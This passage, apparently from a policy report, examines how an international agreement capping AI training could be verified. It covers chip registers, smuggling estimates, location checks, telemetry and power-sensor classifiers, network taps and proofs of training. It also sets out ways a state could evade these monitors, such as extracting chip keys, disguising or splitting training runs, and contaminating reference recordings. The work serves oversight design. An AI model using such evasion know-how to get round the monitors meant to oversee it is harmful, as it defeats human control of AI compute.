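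Where the records leave a gap, officials can interview data centre technicians and repair shops, or investigate unusual electricity use, which might mean visiting every aluminium smelter to check that it is still using its power for smelting. Police can pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Owners might come forward in return for payment or subsidised electricity. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as more useful to national authorities, and electricity data and whistleblowers as more useful to foreign verifiers. They give undercover deals no role in international verification, because running them in another state would raise serious questions of sovereignty.

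The proposed timetable starts with the largest clusters. Officials would begin monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, with staff on site to stop anyone from removing chips. Clusters above 1,000 would follow by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, while the smallest could take two years. Since a few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, most chips would be accounted for quickly. Large data centres could keep operating where they are, but clusters below 1,000 would have to move to shared, monitored facilities.

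Officials should register chips like the hypothetical state's 20,000 on day one, but this depends on somebody reporting or finding them. If the state doesn't declare them, outsiders have to estimate how many chips it has ever obtained and compare that total with the number it declared. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies start this work before the agreement takes effect, but a state that expects the agreement could use the same months to hide chips.

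### Estimates of smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Outsiders have tried hardest to make such an estimate for China, because the US government wants to know whether its export controls work. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the country's chip supply by origin.

| Origin of the chips | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
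| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacture | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the firmest, since the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first, with a median of 530,000, starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports allege left legal channels, and scales this up for undetected cases. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion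 and corporate fraud. The second, with a median of 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume that each one sells.

*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave an earlier estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. The three estimates are compatible but not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS model in its market calculation. A single new case can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 chips when American prosecutors charged Supermicro employees with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

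Trade statistics provide another kind of check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap may not reflect smuggling, since customs offices can classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment in transit came from.

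Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. According to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025), the company planned to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon that go into a chip) across all its models. But Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia makes.

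These estimates are too imprecise to help in the hypothetical case, where the accusers are looking for 20,000 chips. Epoch AI's interval for the number of smuggled chips is 1.3 million wide, 65 times that figure. Outside analysts can tell whether a state has far more chips than it declares, but to detect an extra 20,000 they would need the state's own records and the right to check them.

### Checking where a chip is

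Inspectors cannot recount a million chips every month. A location check lets them confirm from a distance that a chip on the books is still roughly where its owner says it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, which engineers have demonstrated on Nvidia's H100. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so

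greatest possible distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

Suppose the chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark server is in Singapore, some 300 km away. A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can slow a reply down but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean only that the network is busy.

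The evidence is reliable only if the key stays in the chip. Someone who extracts the key can load it onto another computer near the landmark, and that computer can then respond in the chip's place. MIRI notes that chipmakers did not design the security of current chips to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. That security might stop an ordinary smuggler, but probably not a government.

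The method is also too coarse to tell one building from another. This makes it easier for states to accept, because it reveals little about their facilities, but the invented state could move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one in the next town without a noticeable change in the timing. A chip without a network connection does not reply at all, and it may be broken, in storage or running in a secret data centre. If the chip is recorded, inspectors have a reason to ask for it when it does not reply, but no server will contact a chip that was never recorded.

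American law did not require location checks as of 4 December 2026, but Congress was close to changing that. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that they could do so by inspecting sites, collecting sworn statements from customers or having the chips signal their position. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that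 signalling was the cheapest option.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence act. Congress still had to pass the act. The bill would make it possible to locate chips but not to switch off a diverted one. Foster intends to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect.

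Nvidia has meanwhile acted on its own. In December 2025, HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát* described the company's new location software as optional for customers, with code that outsiders could inspect and no ability to shut a chip down. On 30 November 2026, after chief executive Jensen Huang had briefly lost his job over the Megaspeed affair, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that it already covers more than 100,000 processors. That is a small part of the world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

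The tool's cryptographic check of a chip's integrity works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100, according to a summary of Nvidia's documentation on the developer site daily.dev. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not explained what happens to a provider that refuses.

These measures help American officials track American chips. A treaty between the United States and China would require the same checks on Huawei's chips, and China probably wouldn't trust landmark servers that Nvidia runs. The two countries would probably have to operate the servers jointly.

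### Where the accounts break down

For a state with its own chip factories, the production figure in the equation is whatever the state reports. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to DeepSeek researchers cited by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). At that rate, 20,000 H100-equivalents are about 33,000 Ascend 910Cs, which contain two dies each. Those 67,000 dies are about 4 percent of Huawei's planned output for 2026. Some dies on every wafer are faulty, and outsiders do not know how many, so a factory could conceal 4 percent of its output by reporting that more had failed. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the wafers going in and watching workers destroy the faulty dies, but few governments would want foreigners that close to their most advanced factories.

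Chips may become easier to conceal as China's production capacity grows. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei builds factories of its own. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Actual output is far lower, chiefly because AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Verifiers might therefore count the memory to check the number of finished chips, but this too requires knowing the suppliers. No Chinese company yet makes such memory in volume, and Huawei does not disclose who manufactures its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

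The balance does not include rented computing. If the invented state rented 20,000 chips in a neighbouring country, its records could be accurate and show no gap. In ChinaTalk's estimate, rented computing is China's largest source of computing power and the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use it for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over such distances. That seems too optimistic, since the chips in a foreign data centre mainly have to communicate with one another, and the customer only sends in data and collects the result.

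The remedy is for the host state to record who uses its chips. The rules the US Commerce Department tightened in November may do some of this. According to Hindustan Times, they require licences for data centres, wherever they are, that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes restrictions on chip shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which would not affect existing data centres there.

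Mixed chip types complicate the accounting even when every record is accurate. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100. If officials used DeepSeek's figure of 60 percent instead, the 650,000 chips of this type in ChinaTalk's estimate would count for about 109,000 fewer H100-equivalents, a difference more than five times the hidden stock. Estimates for newer models also differ. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, while Tom's Hardware places one version of it between the H100 and the stronger H200.

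This is partly because the exchange rate between chips depends on the work they do. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the 910C does not natively support the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains its models, though the 950 series does. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic speed but may be better at running models for users.

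Officials can avoid most of this by recording individual chips by model and serial number, and converting to H100-equivalents only to estimate computing capacity. Nuclear accountants likewise keep separate balances for plutonium and uranium. If 33,000 Ascend 910Cs are then unaccounted for, the accusers can give the state a list of serial numbers and ask to see those chips.

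## Checking what declared data centres compute

With a complete register, officials would know where every chip is, but not what it computes. Suppose the invented state registers its 20,000 H100-equivalents after all, declares that they run finished models for the public, and secretly trains a new model on them. The serial numbers would all match, yet the state could exceed MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half. The other members need to confirm that the chips do only the declared work, and the state will want them to do this without seeing its models, data or users' conversations.

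*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides this task in two. Verifiers have to check that the declared work happened as the operator described and that the same chips did nothing else. A method can be good at one and useless for the other. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which should suffice alone once it is complete. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power.

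### How training differs from inference

A model produces each token by running its calculation once, from input to output. Training adds a second calculation in the opposite direction, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations. Training repeats these calculations and the updates that follow them in a fairly regular rhythm, which is visible in a chip's power consumption. The exchange of data between chips is visible in network traffic.

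A rack of chips sends out far more data when it helps train a large model than when it serves users. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips serving users at full speed sends out only 1 to 2 megabytes of text a second. If the rack were helping to train a model with a trillion parameters, one set of adjustments at one byte per parameter would be a terabyte, which would take almost six days to send at 2 megabytes a second.

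Developers can reduce these differences by compressing the adjustments or exchanging them less often, and operators can do so by mixing training with other work. The chips may also be doing non-AI work, such as simulating the weather, which a verifier should not mistake for training or inference.

### Security features in the chip

Many AI chips already check their own software. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software carries a digital signature from an approved party. Nvidia's *Workload Isolation* also describes measured boot, which stores a hash of each piece of software the machine loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and can't be used to recover the data. A third feature, confidential computing, keeps a program and its data in a protected area of the chip. The chip can then issue a signed statement that the expected code is running there,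 as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference.

Baker and colleagues would use these features to log the chip's work. System software that the verifier has approved would record each job, and the chip would sign a certificate stating which code and data produced which model. The verifier would receive the certificates but not the model. If the agreement also required safety tests, a program in the protected area could run them and release only a pass or a fail. This method would provide the most direct evidence a verifier could get of the chip's activity, because with the other technical layers the verifier has to infer that activity from outside the chip.

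Confidential computing works only if the chip is trustworthy. A Chinese verifier would have to trust Nvidia, and an American one would have to trust Huawei. The state under inspection would also have the chips in its own buildings, where it could attack them in private. The technology's security record is poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot to test models with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but a trial among willing partners is little evidence that the technology would withstand a hostile government.

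A simpler idea is to read the counters that Nvidia chips already have for measures such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They used the readings to train a classifier to recognise training, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the classifier. Its accuracy was usually above 90 percent against disguises it had not been trained on, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases.

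The classifier also mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. At that rate, a single check of 20,000 chips doing other work would flag about 600 of them. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software reports the counter readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results apply to a hostile operator only if new hardware prevents it from altering those readings.

### Taps on the network

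A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Since the data may include customers' prompts or a model's parameters, no operator would let a rival read the copies. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published online, describes a way to check the data without showing it to the verifier. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and gives the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data into a sealed computing environment. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hashes, repeat the calculation that produced it, and release an answer in an agreed form. The operator cannot substitute innocent data after learning which sample the verifier wants, because the substitute would have a different hash.

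Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. In the draft, the taps are too simple to be reprogrammed, and several taps from separate supply chains compute the same hashes so that each side can compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Both sides would still need to trust the physical installation, including the cabling, the guards and the inspectors.

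The draft aims to identify every calculation of every model, on the grounds that the total number of operations reveals little about which models a site runs or for what purpose. Officials need less than this to enforce a simple cap on training, but they would need something like it to enforce a treaty that also restricted the use of finished models.

A tap misses any data that travels by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) concludes that verifiers need not completely block hidden channels such as radio or sound. In a well-guarded building, shielding, jamming and surprise inspections could probably limit secret traffic to a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years. This conclusion is based on three weeks of literature research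 and would need testing before a treaty relied on it.

Lucid Computing would limit the traffic instead of analysing it. Its design divides a data centre into pods, each just large enough to serve one copy of a model, and caps each pod's outside connection at about 1 gigabit a second. That is enough to carry users' questions and the model's answers, but far too little for ordinary training across many pods. The brief gives an AI-generated estimate that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would need at least 350 times as many chips, or take 350 times as long. Nobody had built the system when the brief appeared. Loosening the cap tenfold would cut the extra chips or time needed by the same factor, and the design gives weaker guarantees for models below the frontier. The invented state's run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's largest estimate, so a traffic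 cap might slow it by much less than 350-fold.

### Sensors and compute accounting

Sensors outside the chip can measure its power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The verifier can own and seal the sensor, and the chip's software can affect the reading only through the work the chip does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, collected 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy on model families that were not in its training data, according to Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Against one kind of disguise, it detected only 48 to 88 percent of cases until they added a test for individual parameter updates.

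Kimpson tried a different method. He recorded what the declared work, inference and idling, looks like and had a program raise an alarm at anything that looked different. He gave the program no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden within inference over a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work with no hidden training. Because the method doesn't rely on a list of known ways to disguise training, a new disguise should be less likely to evade it.

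But the verifier has to make the reference recording on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that if a little training contaminates that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training and still raise no false alarms on honest work, so nobody notices the fault. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these faults, but not all. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator that adapts its methods to evade it.

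A sensor can also help with compute accounting, which resembles the balance of chips in the previous section. Verifiers estimate the operations that the site performed and subtract the declared work:

estimated operations − declared operations = unexplained operations

Suppose that over 30 days the invented state's declared site uses 10,000 megawatt-hours more than it would have used idle. The verifiers have run known jobs on some of the chips and found that each megawatt-hour corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the site performed about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The state declared 1.2 × 10^25, which leaves 2 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, twice MIRI's cap.

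This remainder doesn't prove that the site hid a training run, because the estimate is rough. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percent, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, an honest site would show a remainder at least this large about one time in 13. To detect a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP 95 percent of the time, while falsely flagging one honest site in twenty, verifiers would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 2 percent. That may be difficult, because the energy used per operation depends on the work. Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, which uses power but adds few operations. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power use among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

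Verifiers may learn more from when the excess occurs than from its size. If power use is 17 percent too high every hour of the month, the conversion factor is probably wrong. If the whole excess occurs in one hall during nine nights, verifiers can examine the detailed recordings for those nights and ask the operator for its logs. Baker and colleagues suggest also looking for declared jobs that took longer than they should have, since an operator who shares chips between declared and hidden work will finish the declared work late.

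Accounting is also only as reliable as the declaration. The hypothetical state could eliminate the remainder by declaring inference it never performed, so verifiers have to test whether the declared work was done.

### Repeating random segments

Verifiers can check a declared training run by repeating a small part of it. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data and code used between them. The developer gives the verifier hashes of these records before learning which ones the verifier will test. The verifier then chooses some segments at random, and a trusted cluster starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Researchers call such a record a proof-of-learning. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud) defines a related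 "Proof-of-Training-Data", which a developer can use to convince a verifier what data produced a model, and potentially also how much compute was used.

The verifier needs to repeat surprisingly little. If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier repeats n of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of segments that is false | 10 repeated | 50 repeated | 100 repeated | 300 repeated |
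|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

One false segment in a thousand would probably go unnoticed, but it would also free very little computing power. To fit a run of 10^24 FLOP into 1.2 × 10^25 declared operations, the invented state would have to falsify about a twelfth of them. Repeating 35 random segments would then have a 95 percent chance of exposing the falsification. If the work is divided into 10,000 equal segments, those 35 amount to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 trusted H100s could repeat in 12 days at 40 percent utilisation.

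This calculation assumes that a repeat always exposes a false segment. But the same program can give slightly different results on the same chips, because the order in which they add numbers varies. The verifier therefore has to accept near matches, and an operator might fabricate records that come close enough without doing the work. Baker and colleagues regard tests for such fabrications as an open research problem. A successful repeat also proves only that the declared segment is genuine, so verifiers still need accounting or some other check to show that the chips did nothing else.

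Verifiers can test inference in much the same way. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes an architecture in which all traffic from the operator's computers passes through a device that records hashes of it. The operator must then show that a randomly chosen output matches what a permitted model should produce from the recorded input. A closer match leaves less room in the output to hide results from other work. Either side could provide the computers that repeat the computation, as long as the other side controls the enclosure around them. The designers have sketched a plan for a prototype.

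A zero-knowledge proof might make it unnecessary to repeat the computation. It would prove mathematically that a given computation took place while revealing nothing else about it. Previous studies judged such proofs promising but impractical for frontier models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They note that laws based on training compute now depend on developers' own reports, so even an expensive proof could improve on present practice. It would be unwise to make a treaty depend on such proofs until someone demonstrates one on a very large training run.

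### Compartmentalisation

Repeating a calculation shows that it took place, but not whether it was training. A verifier might be able to tell by reading the code, but the operator will not want to show it. Another ICML 2026 proposal, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, looks for a property that an outsider could check without reading the code. It argues that inference naturally has this property and frontier training cannot.

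Inference divides into small, separate pieces because each answer depends only on a fixed model and one user's input. In a training run, every update builds on all the updates before it, so each piece of a divided run would have to receive the current state of the training from the previous piece.

A long input of a million tokens is about 4 megabytes of text. The training state of a trillion-parameter model, which includes the parameters and some running statistics for each of them, is 8 to 16 terabytes at the 8 to 16 bytes per parameter that Lucid Computing assumes. That is at least two million times as large as the input. Reading a million tokens with such a model takes roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes as much computation as reading 500,000 inputs of that length.

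In one possible check, the operator commits to a fixed model and divides the site's traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs. The verifier selects pairs at random, and the operator has to reproduce each output from its input alone, within limits on data and computing. With a limit of 100 megabytes of input, ordinary requests would pass easily, but a step in a large training run would exceed the limit by a factor of at least 80,000. The verifier needs to see only that the hashes match and that the computation stayed within the limits.

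According to the paper, a data centre could not pass the proposed protocols while performing a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to defeat them. The argument is theoretical, and the abstract reports no trial. A practical test would have to find limits that allow long videos and large collections of documents but block compressed training. The argument also concerns frontier training, whereas a much smaller model has a smaller training state, and fine-tuning may change only a few of a model's parameters. A treaty that capped post-training at MIRI's 10^23 FLOP might therefore need stricter limits than legitimate users would tolerate.

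### Deciding what to check

Diplomats have to choose among these methods before engineers can install any of them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) on 24 November, addresses this choice. It starts with the purpose of an agreement and examines how governments can turn it into concrete claims that somebody can check. For example, "These 20,000 chips ran only registered models in October" can be checked because a verifier could find a computation that contradicts it, whereas "The state is developing AI responsibly" is not concrete enough to check.

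The SAIF paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. These terms seem to classify methods by what gives the other side confidence, whereas Baker and colleagues classify them by the source of the evidence. Oversight would then mean qualified people examining records and facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a domestic model, in which independent auditors have secure access to a developer's confidential information. Its levels of audit range from limited audits of a single system to continuous checks that can withstand deception. Repeated segments, proofs of compartmentalisation and zero-knowledge proofs would fall under the proof-based approach, and chips, taps and sensors under infrastructure.

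The terms overlap, since a proof about traffic needs a tap and a tap needs inspectors to guard it. They are still useful in negotiations because each approach requires a different concession. A government might refuse foreign auditors but accept a sealed meter, or the reverse. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, which matters because each side would suspect a device that the other had designed alone. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

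### Hardware that the other side controls

One objection is that governments with the best hackers will defeat any device they can get hold of. The state being inspected could buy copies of the taps and sensors, practise attacking them in secret, and use only an attack that works every time. The verifier could also cheat by hiding a spying device in its equipment. Governments will therefore carefully weigh the risk that the same equipment could both fail to detect training and expose secrets.

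The usual reply is that the state has to cheat without anyone noticing. A state that wants to remain in the agreement can't keep trying until it succeeds, as an ordinary hacker can, because it loses if the verifier catches it once. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites the principle that cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Several imperfect checks could together meet this condition. For example, each side could install its own traffic limiter on the same cable, so that the stricter limit always applies, or take away randomly chosen devices and dismantle them.

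This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a state caught cheating will face serious consequences, which depends on how the other members respond, and that everyone will agree that cheating has been detected. According to the draft, a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. If a state can explain away every mismatch as a malfunction, the threat of detection will deter cheating much less.

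### From one chip to a data centre

Most of this technology does not yet exist in a form that a treaty could use. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states will be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's tests had eight chips, while the invented state's site has 20,000. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 6,000 times as large.

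One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip, but the same rate across 20,000 chips would produce nearly 2,300 false alarms an hour. Because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, officials could ignore isolated alarms and act only when many chips raise one at the same time. This would remove most false alarms if they occur independently. A software update that changed the behaviour of every chip at once would still trigger alarms on all of them, and single-chip tests cannot measure how often this would happen.

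States have reasons to run trials now rather than wait for a perfect system. Baker and colleagues consider the methods that rely on people the closest to ready, and Lucid Computing claims that its traffic limits need only mature network equipment. *A system overview* uses only parts that should be available off the shelf and aims for deployment in weeks or months. The trials would preferably include teams paid to defeat the equipment. For now, states could agree to ask declared sites to accept meters and traffic limits, but if these detected nothing, states could not treat that as proof that no training took place.

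### Reinforcement learning

Better equipment alone would not solve the problem posed by reinforcement learning, in which much of the training consists of inference. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on H200 servers in which a small group of servers held the parameters and computed the updates, while a larger group generated the attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning that combined training with long attempts in which the model used software tools. A sensor on one of the generating servers would correctly record inference, even though the server was part of a training run.

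Even if everything happens at one declared site, verifiers can look for the updates, which take place on some of the servers and which the additional test by Gargiulo and Kulp was built to find. They can also look for new parameters being sent to the generating servers. In the Mellum2 run, the trainer sent these servers new parameters after its updates, whereas a public service can use the same model for weeks. An agreement could therefore require operators to register each version of a model and limit how often a site may load a new one. This would inconvenience developers who improve their models frequently, but verifiers could then check how often the model changes, which is simpler than determining what kind of computation is running.

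The state could instead split the work between sites, as in the earlier example where generating the attempts takes 80 percent of the operations. If its 20,000 declared chips generated attempts full time, it would need only 5,000 hidden chips to compute the updates. The attempts are text, so they could leave the declared site disguised as answers to users. The new parameters are harder to bring back unnoticed, because a terabyte takes more than two hours to enter a pod at 1 gigabit a second, and every pod needs a copy. But compressed updates can be far smaller than the full model. If they are small enough to pass as ordinary requests, and the site's checks do not detect that the model has changed, the hidden chips would be the best remaining evidence.

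## Searching for hidden sites and divided runs

Suppose the invented state registers nothing and runs its 20,000 H100-equivalents in a secret building. The other members may suspect from the chip accounts that hardware is missing, but they still have to find a site that draws about 28 MW without knowing which part of the country to search.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses the term national technical means for methods that a state can use with little or no access, such as its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services. Other methods depend on the suspect's permission or on rules about the chips themselves. A state that hides its chips will presumably keep them outside any such rules, so the search usually begins without its help.

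### Satellite and infrared images

Optical satellites show only the outside of a building, so analysts recognise a data centre mainly by the equipment around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the usual signs: a large hall with a flat, pale roof, a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment with visible fans. A warehouse may have the same roof and footprint, but trucks and loading bays line its edges.

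Cooling is the most useful sign, because nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres and need cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. The hypothetical site might cover 4,000 square metres, so large towers beside it would be unusual. Cooling equipment at smaller sites is much more ordinary.

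| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Where else analysts see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor units beside a container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this single analysis. The invented site is nearly three times the size of the smallest site the program reliably found, but its owner would be trying to hide it, whereas the owners in the sample apparently were not. Towers next to a steelworks or a chemical plant would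 attract little attention.

More efficient chips make the same computing power harder to detect. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its data centre directory updated in September 2026, estimates that the site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent, not counting cooling, would fall from 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. At 0.44 kW each, the invented state's stock would need less than 9 MW.

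Infrared images can help show whether a site is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling equipment that filled its roof was uniformly cold, so the company concluded that the unit was not yet operating. A suspected state would be unlikely to allow foreign drones that close. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, photographed a large data centre in Texas from orbit at 3.5-metre resolution and claims that the image reveals the site's activity. That data centre mines bitcoin, which produces the same kind of heat as training. A state could also release the heat into a river or the sea, where it is harder to detect.

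### What public trackers have achieved

Epoch AI runs the most ambitious public search for AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The share is low partly because Epoch AI looked for the largest sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though it doesn't always know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, fifty times the invented state's stock.

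Epoch AI's search for data centres begins with news, satellite images and earlier research, and continues with permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any of these sources, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It also may not know who uses a site it has found. For example, it names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

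The size estimates are rough. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW, Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW. With the same proportional error, analysts who found the invented site would estimate its capacity at between 19 and 47 MW, or roughly 13,000 to 33,000 chips.

Images are better for checking claims about a known site. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists study found that the foundations were still unfinished that month, and that the steel was only nearing completion around August. According to the study, optical images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, which are much larger than the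 invented one.

None of this work tests the methods against a government that is hiding a site. The closest test is against commercial secrecy. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports finding more than 500 planned American sites, even though developers often operate through obscure holding companies, as Meta did with one called Wildcat LLC. But American developers have to apply for permits and local newspapers write about them, whereas a government can classify the permits and silence the newspapers.

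### Power, purchases and construction

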